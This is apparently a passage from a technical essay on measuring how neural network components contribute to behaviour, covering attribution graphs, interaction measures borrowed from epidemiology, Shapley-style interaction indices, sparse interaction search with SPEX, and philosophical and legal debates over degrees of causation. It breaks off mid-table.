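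Completeness also requires that the scored units carry everything that reaches the output. Melander and colleagues point out that the contributions of one MLP or attention layer in a vision transformer are not complete, because they leave out the signal that bypasses the layer. Ablating the entire layer lowered performance by only about 10 percent. The contributions of the whole residual stream at the end of a block are complete.

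### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, make whole chains of attributions add up by replacing part of the model. They train sparse features to reproduce the MLP outputs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values from the real run. They also add error nodes equal to the difference between the real MLP outputs and the features' reconstruction.

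In the resulting attribution graph, the edge from feature s to feature t equals the activation of s times the combined weight of the direct paths between them. The edges into a feature sum exactly to its input before the activation threshold.

Removal effects can fail to sum to a feature's activation even within this graph. Suppose a feature receives an input of 1 along each of two edges and passes on the total only if it is above 1.5. The edges sum to 2, which is the feature's activation. But removing either edge's source leaves a total input of 1, so the activation falls from 2 to 0. Each source therefore has a removal effect of 2, and the two effects sum to 4, twice the activation.

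An error node contains whatever the features failed to reconstruct at one layer and position. It has no incoming edges, so the graph includes the effects of the error but not its causes. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest set of features had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. In one case, Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

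Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. In one example from a smaller 18-layer model, 80 percent of the input to nodes, weighted by their importance, came from sources other than error nodes. Only 61 percent of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens. These percentages use the absolute values of the edges, rescaled so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. For example, edges of +3 and −2 become 60 and 40 percent. The shares of influence therefore sum to 100 percent partly because the method discards signs.

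Freezing attention hides the causes of the attention pattern itself. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and the model later completes "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended there because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest attributing attention to pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. Pairs are a natural fit because attention scores are products of queries and keys, but dividing a pair's score between its two features would again require a rule.

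Anthropic released software for making these graphs for open-weights models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

To test how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the changes in downstream features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the size of the measured effect was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs can show which features strongly affect which others.

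Their predictions of the exact changes were less reliable. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the substitute model and the real model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The normalized squared error was about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over later layers, especially in the size of the changes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization divisors are partly responsible. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, instead of zero, to change the model's output meaningfully.

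Both tests kept attention frozen in the real model too. The ablation test also fixed the MLP outputs over a range of three layers, which blocked some of the responses that an ordinary ablation would allow. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that under these conditions the direct effects of one feature on another are nearly certain to match the graph, so the experiments mainly test longer chains. The correlation of 0.72 therefore does not measure how closely the graphs would predict removal effects if attention could also change.

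## How should interaction between components be measured?

Shapley values and integrated gradients give two components the same scores whether the part of the model that reads them computes AND or OR. We therefore have to measure the interaction separately to find out how the components combine.

Epidemiologists often start from ratios, because many of their studies compare people who have a disease with people who don't, and such studies do not yield absolute rates. Let RR be a group's rate of disease divided by the rate among people with neither exposure. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* gives three measures of interaction for exposures A and B:

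- The relative excess risk due to interaction: RERI = RR(both) − RR(A) − RR(B) + 1
- The attributable proportion: AP = RERI / RR(both)
- The synergy index: S = (RR(both) − 1) / ((RR(A) − 1) + (RR(B) − 1))

If the effects of the exposures add, RERI and AP are 0 and S is 1. In the head and neck cancer table, the background rate is 1, so the ratios are 12 for smoking and alcohol together, 4 for smoking alone and 3 for alcohol alone. RERI is 12 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 6. AP is 6/12, or half of all cases among people with both habits, and S is 11/5, or 2.2.

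AP also equals the overlap between attributable fractions. The fractions for smoking and alcohol sum to 142 percent, but giving up both habits would prevent only 92 percent of cases. The difference of 50 percentage points is AP, and the same subtraction gives AP for any two exposures.

RERI and AP are hard to apply to networks because RERI divides by v(neither) and AP by v(both), and a logit difference can be zero or negative. Dividing the interaction contrast by the total effect avoids this problem unless the total effect is near zero. In the cancer example, the result is 6/11, or 55 percent. S needs no change and is the total effect divided by the sum of the restoring effects. It is ½ under the OR reader and infinite under the AND reader, where the restoring effects sum to zero. Kendiukhov's ratio for Geneformer looks similar but has removal effects in the denominator, so synergy lowers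 that ratio and raises S.

### The same cancers without an interaction

On a multiplicative scale, the cancer data contain no interaction, because smoking multiplies the rate by 4, alcohol by 3, and the two together by 12, which is 4 × 3.

Many researchers test for interaction by adding a product term to a regression model. If the model predicts the logarithm of the rate, the product term measures departures from multiplication, and here it would be zero. *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* shows how to compute RERI from the coefficients of such a model. With no product term, its formula simplifies to

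RERI = (RR(A) − 1) × (RR(B) − 1)

which is 3 × 2 = 6 for the cancer rates. Effects that multiply exactly therefore cannot also add, unless one of the exposures has no effect. If both exposures matter, there is an interaction on at least one of the two scales.

The sign of an interaction can also depend on the scale. In Pearce and Greenland's asbestos example, the risks per 1,000 people are 1 with neither exposure, 5 with asbestos alone, 10 with smoking alone and 35 with both. The interaction contrast is +21, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale. But multiplying the risk ratios gives an expected joint risk of 50, so the interaction is negative on the multiplicative scale.

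In *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, Thompson and Zhao (2020) analyze a dataset in which two common regression models detect no departure from multiplicative effects. They recommend wider use of a linear model, which tests directly whether the effects add.

### Probabilities, log probabilities and logits

Interpretability researchers face the same choice when they pick a behavior score. In the earlier example with two possible answers, each of two components adds 2 to a logit difference that starts at −4. The table also shows the log probability of the right answer.

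| Working components | Logit difference | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 |
| Either one alone | −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 | −0.69 |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | +0.28 | −0.46 |

The components are additive when measured by logit difference, synergistic by probability and redundant by log probability. The last result holds for any starting value because log probability rises more slowly as the logit difference grows. Any two components that each raise the logit difference by a fixed amount will therefore look redundant on this scale.

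Some interactions persist under any strictly increasing rescaling of the score. Under the AND reader, restoring A changes nothing when B is at baseline but raises the score when B works. After rescaling, the first change is still zero and the second is still positive. The same reasoning applies to the OR reader and to any component that helps in one context and hurts in another. Such an interaction is better evidence about how the network works than one that appears only when we measure probabilities.

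For decisions about public health, the additive scale is usually the right one. Suppose a program can help only a limited number of smokers to quit. Quitting divides the cancer rate by 4 in both drinkers and nondrinkers, but it prevents 9 cases per 100,000 person-years among drinkers and only 3 among nondrinkers. The program would therefore prevent three times as many cancers by enrolling drinkers instead of nondrinkers. Pearce and Greenland trace to papers from around 1980 the argument that the relevant measure is the difference in risk if the costs of a decision depend on the number of cases.

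For a network, the natural scale also depends on the question. Probabilities or accuracy are appropriate for measuring how often a model will give a wrong answer after an intervention, even if the interactions come partly from the final conversion of logits into probabilities. The logit difference is better for studying how components combine inside the model, because it is nearly linear in the final residual stream. Log probability suits questions about training, because language models are trained to maximize it.

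Pearce and Greenland consider it essential to report the separate and joint effects instead of only adding a product term to a model. The equivalent for two components is to report v(neither), v(A), v(B) and v(both). Readers can then convert scores from a single prompt to another scale, but if the scores are averaged over many prompts, the researcher has to convert them before averaging.

### One term for every set

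With more than two components, an interaction can involve any number of them. The terms m(T) from the proof about Shapley values describe all of these interactions. Game theorists call them Harsanyi dividends, and mathematicians call the list of them the Möbius transform of v. For a set T,

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) v(R)

where R runs over all subsets of T, including T itself and the empty set. Adding the terms for every subset of S gives back v(S) exactly.

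Bladder cancer data that VanderWeele and Richardson reprint illustrate the terms. The data come from a study of 215 patients and 191 people without the disease. The three factors are smoking and variants of two genes, NAT1 and NAT2. The study reports odds ratios, which approximate risk ratios when a disease is rare.

| Factors present | Odds ratio | Term m for this set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
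| NAT1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| NAT2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Smoking | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| NAT1 and NAT2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Smoking and NAT1 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Smoking and NAT2 | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| All three | 6.3 | 3.0 |

People with all three factors have an excess of 5.3 over the background, and 3.0 of it comes from the three-way term. An analysis of only single factors and pairs would miss more than half of the excess. But the estimate is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio of 6.3 runs from 2.0 to 20.3, and the three-way term combines all eight numbers in the table, each with its own error.

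The interaction terms also depend on whether we start from the baseline and add components or start from the intact network and remove them. In the network whose behavior needs "(A and B) or C", the nonzero terms from the baseline are +1 for {C}, +1 for {A, B} and −1 for all three, so A interacts with B but not, as a pair, with C. From the intact network, A and C interact as a pair, and so do B and C, but A and B do not. The terms from the baseline match the causal pies, and those from the intact network (the cross-interactions of patching) match the smallest sets whose removal destroys the behavior. A claim that two components interact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the state of the others.

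### Three interaction indices

A complete list has 2^n terms, so researchers usually report scores only for single components and pairs. They then need a rule for what to do with the larger interactions. The three best-known rules all generalize the Shapley value:

- The Shapley interaction index, which Guillermo Owen proposed for pairs in 1972 and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended to larger sets in 1999, averages the interaction contrast of a pair over the possible states of the other components. To choose a state, we treat the pair as one component, put all components in random order, and let those before the pair work.
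- The Shapley-Taylor index comes from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. When it stops at pairs, each single component gets its restoring effect. Each pair gets the average of its interaction contrast with only those components working that come before both members in a random order.
- Faith-Shap, from Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, chooses the scores that best predict v for all sets of components. It minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors, and the predictions must be exact when no components work and when all of them do.

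A behavior that needs all three of A, B and C separates them. Its only nonzero term is the three-way term, which equals 1.

| Index | Each single component | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three indices satisfy versions of the symmetry, null player and additivity axioms. The Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single components but violates efficiency, the axiom that the scores sum to the total effect. The excess over the total effect grows as interactions involve more components. If a behavior requires twelve heads together, the scores of the pairs alone sum to six times the total effect.

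Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both satisfy efficiency. Shapley-Taylor keeps larger interactions out of the scores for single components and divides them equally among pairs. Faith-Shap drops this separation to predict the behavior score more accurately. In the example, the true value is 0 whether one or two components are working. Faith-Shap predicts −1/6 for one and 1/6 for two, while Shapley-Taylor predicts 0 and 1/3, with twice the squared error. But Faith-Shap gives every component a negative score, even though no component ever lowers the behavior score.

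Tsai and colleagues give an example that favors their index, Faith-Shap. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.1 through friction. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the numbers that define the task. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody can do the task alone, and each pair +0.1, as if working together helped. If each pair loses 0.2 instead, the full group achieves nothing, and every Shapley-Taylor score is zero even though a group of five would achieve 3.

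This is a good argument for using Faith-Shap to summarize how v behaves across many sets, but it does not show that the scores describe the mechanism. Once pairs are included, the shared axioms and efficiency together do not determine the scores, so each index needs a further requirement. As with the single scores, the data do not determine how to divide a three-way interaction among pairs.

### Finding the few large interactions

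96 attention heads can form about 8 × 10^28 different sets, so methods that enumerate interactions are limited to around 20 components. To study more components, researchers assume that most interactions are close to zero and search for the exceptions.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this with a different expansion, the Fourier transform:

F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) v(S)

Here S runs over every set of components. F(T) is half the difference between the average score when an even number of T's members work and the average when an odd number do. Random errors mostly cancel in F(T) because it averages over all 2^n measurements, but they accumulate in the Möbius transform. If the measurements have independent errors of equal size, the error in a three-way Möbius term is about 2.8 times that of a single measurement, and the error in a ten-way term is 32 times that of a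 single measurement.

SPEX chooses its ablations so that the Fourier terms fall into groups whose sums it can compute from relatively few runs. If few terms are large, many groups contain only one large term. SPEX then repeats the runs with the states of selected components reversed. This changes the sign of the large term if its set contains an odd number of the selected components, so the pattern of signs identifies the set. SPEX uses an error-correcting code to select the components, which makes the identification robust to noise.

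Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on inputs with up to about 1,000 words or sentences. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", scoring words individually gives "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX finds that the two work together as a double negative. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trolley problem with an obvious right answer, which GPT-4o mini gave only 8 percent of the time. Shapley-based scores attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but replacing it with synonyms hardly helped. SPEX found an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley", and replacing all four words nearly eliminated the errors.

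With 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five members. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by assuming that large interactions are hierarchical, meaning that smaller sets within a strongly interacting set tend to interact strongly too. On two tasks, when Butler and colleagues removed one member from each set with one of the largest Fourier terms, more than 80 percent of the resulting smaller sets also had terms among the largest. ProxySPEX runs the model on random sets of inputs and fits decision trees to the results, because trees learn hierarchical structure well. It then extracts the Fourier terms from the trees. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical.

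They also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. The behavior score was accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. For each of three groups of three layers, they measured accuracy on 5,000 random sets of the group's 96 heads, with the other heads in the group set to zero. This took about two and a half hours per group on one GPU. On their poster for the study, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues report how the squared Fourier terms divide:

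| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The squared terms sum to the variance of the fitted score across random sets of heads. In the last three layers, the best additive model would therefore account for about half of this variance. Butler and colleagues conclude that heads in early layers contribute mostly independently and that interactions matter more in later layers.

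The percentages make the heads look more additive than they are. For two heads, A and B, under an AND or OR reader, the Fourier terms for A, B and the pair have equal size, so the single heads get 67 percent. A group of layers made up only of separate AND and OR pairs would therefore have the same single-head share as layers 14 to 16. Because the terms are squared, the percentages also do not distinguish synergy from redundancy.

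The ablation method also creates some interaction. When Butler and colleagues set heads to zero, they scaled up the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate, so each head's contribution depended on how many others in its layer were working. This rescaling directly adds interactions within layers but not across them. It applies to all three groups, so it alone does not explain the rise from 8 to 39 percent, but the rise could change with another baseline or with a logit difference as the score.

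Accounting for interactions helped with pruning. Butler and colleagues chose which heads to keep using either ProxySPEX or a purely additive model, and tested both sets of choices on 111 other questions. The ProxySPEX choices gave higher accuracy in every comparison. One question changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, so the smaller differences are not strong evidence.

An additive model may be enough for some purposes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method that ignores interactions to look for the heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for math. Removing the top five heads found with 300 evaluations reduced math accuracy about as much as removing the top five from ProxySPEX with 500. The additive method searched all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX searched only 96 and had a tenth of its original budget. The result suggests that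 modeling interactions is unnecessary for finding a few heads with large effects. It provides little evidence about heads that substitute for each other, which an additive model tends to underrate.

### Scores that explain other scores

A component's attribution can depend on the other components. Baniecki and colleagues measure this dependence with meta-attributions. To find how much component B contributes to component A's attribution, they keep A present and compute B's Shapley value with A's attribution as the quantity to explain. A's original attribution equals the sum of its meta-attributions and the attribution it would have with no other components working.

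In the cancer example, smoking's Shapley value is 6 excess cases. Among people who do not drink it would be 3, so alcohol contributes the other 3. Alcohol's Shapley value of 5 likewise splits into 2 of its own and 3 from smoking. Applying the Shapley formula twice without keeping the first cause present would assign smoking 4.5 cases of its own and alcohol 3.5, although their separate effects are 3 and 2.

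Meta-attributions work for any attribution method, and for some methods they have a direction. For example, when integrated gradients is applied to the function x₁ + x₁x₂², with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the second input contributes 1/3 to the first one's score, while the first contributes 2/3 to the second one's. This asymmetry comes from how the function curves between the baseline and the input, so it does not show that one input has more causal influence on the other. If each input can only be 0 or 1, then x₂² equals x₂, and the interaction is symmetric.

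Baniecki and colleagues applied the method to words, image patches and concepts, not to heads or neurons. For components, meta-attributions would show how much of a head's score depends on each other head. They would also depend on the original score's baseline and its rule for dividing interactions. For example, if the behavior needs A, B and C together, B and C each contribute 1/6 to A's Shapley value of 1/3, although neither contributes anything without the other.

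### What the sign of an interaction shows

We would expect a positive interaction contrast if a later component needs both A and B, but several other mechanisms also produce one. A and B may work in series, or their outputs may add before passing through a function that curves upward. A may also only repair damage from B. For example, if the behavior score is 0 with neither component, 0 with A alone, −1 with B alone and 0 with both, the contrast is +1 even though neither component promotes the behavior.

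Epidemiologists reached the same conclusion about disease. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), quoted by Thompson and Zhao, define biological interaction as two exposures that "physically interact to bring about the outcome". A positive contrast does not establish this, since two causes can be parts of the same sufficient cause even if they act years apart, like the old head injury and the icy path. Some epidemiologists have therefore proposed dropping the term "biological interaction".

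A negative contrast is equally ambiguous. It can mean that either component alone is enough to produce the behavior, that a later component counteracts what the earlier one writes, or that the score is close to its maximum.

An average contrast of zero can hide interactions that cancel, as in Pearce and Greenland's cohort of two people. In a network, interactions can cancel across prompts if two heads are both necessary on some prompts and interchangeable on others. They can also cancel on a single prompt, for example when a behavior requires any two of three heads, A, B and C. The contrast between A and B is +1 when C is at baseline, because the behavior then requires both, and −1 when C works, because either is then enough. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0. Faith-Shap also gives each pair 0 and gives each head 1/3, as it would for three heads with equal, additive effects.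 Shapley-Taylor gives each pair +1/3 because it puts more weight on contexts where few components work.

For a pair of heads that a researcher already suspects, the separate contrasts take little compute to measure. Each contrast takes four runs per prompt, and it is measured once with the rest of the network intact and once with the components that might substitute for the pair ablated. Counting how many prompts have a positive contrast and how many have a negative one in each condition would reveal both kinds of cancellation in this example, which no single index does.

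## Is there a fact about how much each cause contributed?

Measuring the behavior score for every combination of two components shows how each one's effect depends on the other. Is there a further fact about how much each contributed? Philosophers, biologists and lawyers have argued over the same question about crops, fires and votes.

### Bricks and mortar

The best-known argument that there is no fact about how much each interacting cause contributed comes from a 1974 paper on human genetics, reprinted as Lewontin (2006), *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of brick and mortar. Lewontin thinks it is just as absurd to divide a person's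 height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment.

Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by dividing up variation instead. Analysis of variance splits the differences between members of a population into parts due to genes, to environment and to their interaction. Lewontin objects that the split depends on which genes and environments are common.

Suppose a plant flowers only if it has a certain gene and gets enough water, and that the two occur independently. If half the plants have the gene and 90 percent get enough water, the gene accounts for 82 percent of the variance in flowering, water for 9 percent and the interaction for 9 percent. If 90 percent have the gene and half get enough water, the gene accounts for 9 percent and water for 82 percent, even though flowering still depends on the gene and water in the same way in every plant.

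Lewontin points out that eliminating a source of variation can even increase the total variation. If half the plants have the gene but only 10 percent get enough water, 5 percent flower. Watering them all removes the variation in water, but half now flower, so the variance in flowering rises from 0.0475 to 0.25.

Lewontin says we need the norm of reaction, a table of how each genotype turns out in each environment, to predict what an intervention will do. This is like reporting v for every combination of components. He plots the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, and many of the curves cross, so which of two genotypes survives better can depend on the temperature.

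He allows that analysis of variance reflects how the causes work in one case, when the effects of genes and environment add. But finding little interaction in one population does not establish that they add, because interactions tend to look small over a narrow range of environments. The same caution applies to patching between nearly identical prompts.

Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, says it is widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit in a single case. One of them may still be responsible for more of the variation in a population, but Northcott argues that analysis of variance is a poor way to measure even that.

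### Forces on a particle

In 1988, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished cases where we can separate the contributions of causes from cases where we can only compare the differences they make. Forces on a particle are in the first group, because we know from physics what acceleration each force would produce alone and that these accelerations add. If one force alone would produce an acceleration of 3 and another an acceleration of 1 in the same direction, they contribute 75 and 25 percent of the total.

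Genes and environment belong to the second group. A plant with genes but no environment would not grow, so we can't divide its height into a part from genes and a part from environment. We can only ask how much the height would change with other genes or in other soil.

Even when such differences add, they do not divide up the whole height. Suppose one variety of corn grows to 50 cm in rich soil and 40 cm in poor soil, while another grows to 30 cm and 20 cm. For a 50 cm plant, the better variety made a difference of 20 cm and the better soil a difference of 10 cm. These account for the 30 cm by which the plant exceeds the worst combination, but they do not divide the remaining 20 cm between variety and soil. Lewontin's exception therefore gives each cause a definite share only of a difference, and only once someone has chosen a comparison. In a network, that difference is the total effect,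 v(all) − v(none), and the comparison is the baseline.

### The case for a fixed total

Some totals are fixed whether or not the causes interact. If a fire does $100,000 of damage and several companies have to pay for it, their payments should sum to $100,000. The court has to divide the bill somehow, even if no fact determines each company's share.

Refusing to divide the loss can also be unfair. Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers. *Cause and Context* (Kaiserman 2016), a philosophy thesis, reports the longstanding complaint that the richest defendant therefore tends to pay, even if it contributed very little. Shares that sum to 100 percent also have an advantage, since nobody can claim more credit without saying who should get less.

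A weaker argument is that a fixed total makes shares comparable. Comparison requires only a common denominator, so removal effects divided by the total effect are comparable even when they sum to 200 percent.

Researchers have proposed several ways to divide responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value, partly because it guarantees that agents who contribute nothing get no responsibility. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) starts from the sets of causes that are just sufficient for the effect, which correspond to complete causal pies. It counts how many of these sets each cause belongs to, then divides each count by the sum of all the counts.

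In Kaiserman's example, a committee's chair has two votes, three other members have one each, and a motion needs three votes to pass. All four vote for a motion not to replace some outdated equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair and any one other member would have been enough to pass the motion, as would the three others without the chair. The chair belongs to three of these four sets and each other member to two, so Braham and van Hees's measure gives the chair 3/9 of the responsibility and the others 2/9 each.

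### Contributing to a causing

Kaiserman argues that causes can contribute to different degrees when they produce an effect together, even though causation itself does not come in degrees. For example, if two people surround a tree by joining hands, neither surrounds it alone, but the one with longer arms contributes more.

Each just-sufficient set of causes produces what Kaiserman calls a causing of the effect. If the causes C₁ to Cₙ together caused E, the degree to which Cᵢ contributed to that causing is

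P(E | Cᵢ) / Σ_j P(E | C_j)

Here P(E | Cᵢ) is the chance of the effect if an intervention brings about Cᵢ, and the sum runs over all the causes in the set.

The degrees within each causing sum to 1 because the formula normalizes them, but an effect can have several causings, so its degrees need not sum to 1. The employee's injury has four causings, so its degrees sum to 4. If each member has an independent 50 percent chance of voting for the motion, the chance of the injury is 0.875 if the chair votes for it and 0.625 if a particular ordinary member does. In a causing by the chair and one ordinary member, the chair therefore contributes 58 percent and the other member 42 percent. In the causing by the three ordinary members, each contributes a third.

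Kaiserman divides each P(E | Cᵢ) by the sum of these chances so that the degrees of contribution do not depend on how likely the effect was anyway. This works if a higher background chance multiplies every P(E | Cᵢ) by the same factor, but not in general. Suppose the effect has a chance of 0.2 given one cause and 0.4 given another, which makes their degrees 33 and 67 percent. If an unrelated process could also have produced the effect, with a chance of 0.5, the chances become 0.6 and 0.7 and the degrees 46 and 54 percent. A common factor also cancels in the ratio of two chances, so making the degrees sum to 1 adds no information about the causes.

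The degrees also depend on how common the causes are. Suppose an AND reader produces its output only when heads A and B both work, and that A works on 10 percent of inputs and B, independently, on 90 percent. When both work, A's degree is 90 percent and B's is 10 percent, because B is much more likely to be working already when A is restored than A is when B is restored. This fits the way people credit a light switch instead of the wiring, but the output needed both heads equally on this occasion. If we assume that B works, A is the only cause of the output, with a degree of 100 percent. Kaiserman accepts this dependence on context.

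In law, he would make each wrongdoer liable in proportion to its contribution. He compares two cases in which two companies' faulty equipment starts fires:

- The fires are small and destroy a house only because they merge. The companies split the liability, for example 40 to 60.
- Each fire is large enough to destroy the house alone, and both arrive at the same time. Each company is fully liable, so the liabilities sum to 200 percent.

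In the second case, the owner can collect only once, because one company's payment covers the whole loss. Kaiserman makes each committee member liable for their largest degree of contribution, which is 58 percent for the chair and 42 percent for each of the others. These sum to well over 100 percent, but the employee, too, can collect only until the loss is covered. The need for payments with a fixed total is therefore not a conclusive reason to give the causes shares with a fixed total.

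One objection to Kaiserman's proposal is that if the company with the 60 percent share is bankrupt, the owner of the house has to absorb 60 percent of the loss. Kaiserman replies that the state should help the owner, since tort law exists to correct wrongs and not to redistribute wealth. Another objection is that a killer could lower his liability by recruiting an accomplice so that neither wound is fatal alone, much as a component's Shapley value can fall when we count another component as two. Kaiserman suggests treating the two conspirators as a single group agent.

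### Degrees without a budget

Responsibility can also come in degrees that have no fixed sum. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. The degrees sum to 6 in the first election and 11/6 in the second.

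Suppose a behavior needs "(A and B) or C", and all three components are working. Removing A stops the behavior only if C is already gone. That requires one prior change, so A's degree is 1/2, as is B's. Removing C stops the behavior only if A or B is already gone, which also requires one prior change, so C's degree is 1/2 too. The three degrees sum to 150 percent.

The next table compares four measures when all the components work. Kaiserman's degrees are calculated on the assumption that each component is equally likely to work and independent of the others.

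| Measure | AND: A, B | OR: A, B | "(A and B) or C": A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½, ½ |
| Kaiserman | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | ½, ½, 1 |
| Braham and van Hees | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ⅙, ⅙, ⅔ |

The two measures that always sum to 1 give the same values for AND and OR. The values of the other two differ between AND and OR, but in opposite directions. Chockler and Halpern's degree is highest when the outcome would not have happened without the cause, while Kaiserman's is highest when the cause was enough by itself.

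The philosopher Carolina Sartorio uses a contrast of this kind to argue that there are no degrees of causation. Her 2020 article, *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, compares two assassins whose bullets are each enough to kill the victim with two whose bullets are both necessary. The bullets contribute more in the second case if a larger contribution means being closer to necessary, but more in the first if it means being closer to sufficient. The question matters for the ethics of war, where, as Sartorio explains, some theorists hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war.

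Her puzzle is a good argument against a single scale of contribution, but it doesn't invalidate either measurement. They measure removal effects and restoring effects, which we can report separately.

Counting only the smallest number of changes also discards information. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) studies which states of a system are responsible for a particular run. It uses switching sets, which are sets of states that can change the outcome together. It notes that a measure based on the smallest switching set ranks a state with one set of size 3 above a state with hundreds of size 4. The Shapley value reverses this ranking. In the table, Chockler and Halpern's measure similarly gives A and C the same degree, although C can produce the behavior alone and A can't.

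### Averaging over what to hold fixed

A recent method replaces the single smallest change with an average over many changes. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) introduces it with the example of a bank that rejects all women and checks credit only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. Changing only her gender or only her credit would not have gotten her the loan, because the bank rejects men who fail the credit check and rejects women without checking.

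Philosophers who study actual causation (what caused an outcome in a particular case) handle this by holding some facts fixed. Alice did not in fact fail a credit check. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan. If we change her credit instead, she still doesn't get it, so her gender was the cause.

Urbaniak and colleagues turn this test into a score called probabilistic causal impact. They repeatedly choose some possible causes to change and other facts to hold fixed, and measure how often the outcome depends on the chosen causes. In their benchmark, an exact search for actual causes ran out of time at 17 variables, while their sampling method found the right cause 85 percent of the time with 89 variables. The method requires a causal model that they can rerun under interventions, and a neural network already is one.

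The scores are not rescaled to a fixed total, and they depend on weights that the analyst chooses. Suppose an analyst changes head A alone, head B alone and both together equally often, without holding anything else fixed. Each head then scores 2/3 under AND and 1/3 under OR, for sums of 133 and 67 percent. If the analyst changed only one head at a time, both heads would score zero under OR. Urbaniak and colleagues warn that comparing two causes' raw scores is fair only if the analyst tests both equally often. They argue that SHAP relies on a similar, unstated choice, because averaging over sets of every size makes its scores sum to the total.

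### Which disagreements are about facts?

Experiments can settle some of these disputes. Lewontin and the geneticists who assumed additivity disagreed about whether norms of reaction are parallel, and growing the same genotypes in several environments would show who was right. There are also facts about whether each of two fires could have destroyed the house alone, and whether one had already destroyed it before the other arrived. Running a network with every combination of a few components shows whether their effects add. If they do, removal effects, restoring effects and Shapley values agree.

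Under AND, however, someone who gives each head 50 percent and someone who gives each 100 percent can agree about the result of every possible experiment but disagree about what the number is for. A safety inspector deciding which of two merging fires to prevent needs to know that preventing either one would save the house, so 100 percent is the useful figure for both. A court dividing the cost needs figures that sum to the cost, or a rule for when to stop collecting. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld also considers dividing legal responsibility by comparing causes, and starts from the different things people can mean when they say one cause was more important than another.

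Blame depends on more than the causal facts. Chockler and Halpern define degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what the agent knew. Two people can therefore play the same causal role and deserve different amounts of blame. English courts consider blameworthiness when they divide damages, but Kaiserman thinks they should not, because punishment belongs to criminal law. More evidence about how the fire spread would not resolve that disagreement.

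## What can be concluded from a component's importance score?

Like the safety inspector and the court, researchers with different questions about a component need different numbers.

| Question | Quantity that answers it | Forward passes per prompt pair |
|---|---|---|
| What breaks if this part fails? | Removal effect: v(all) − v(all except A) | 3 |
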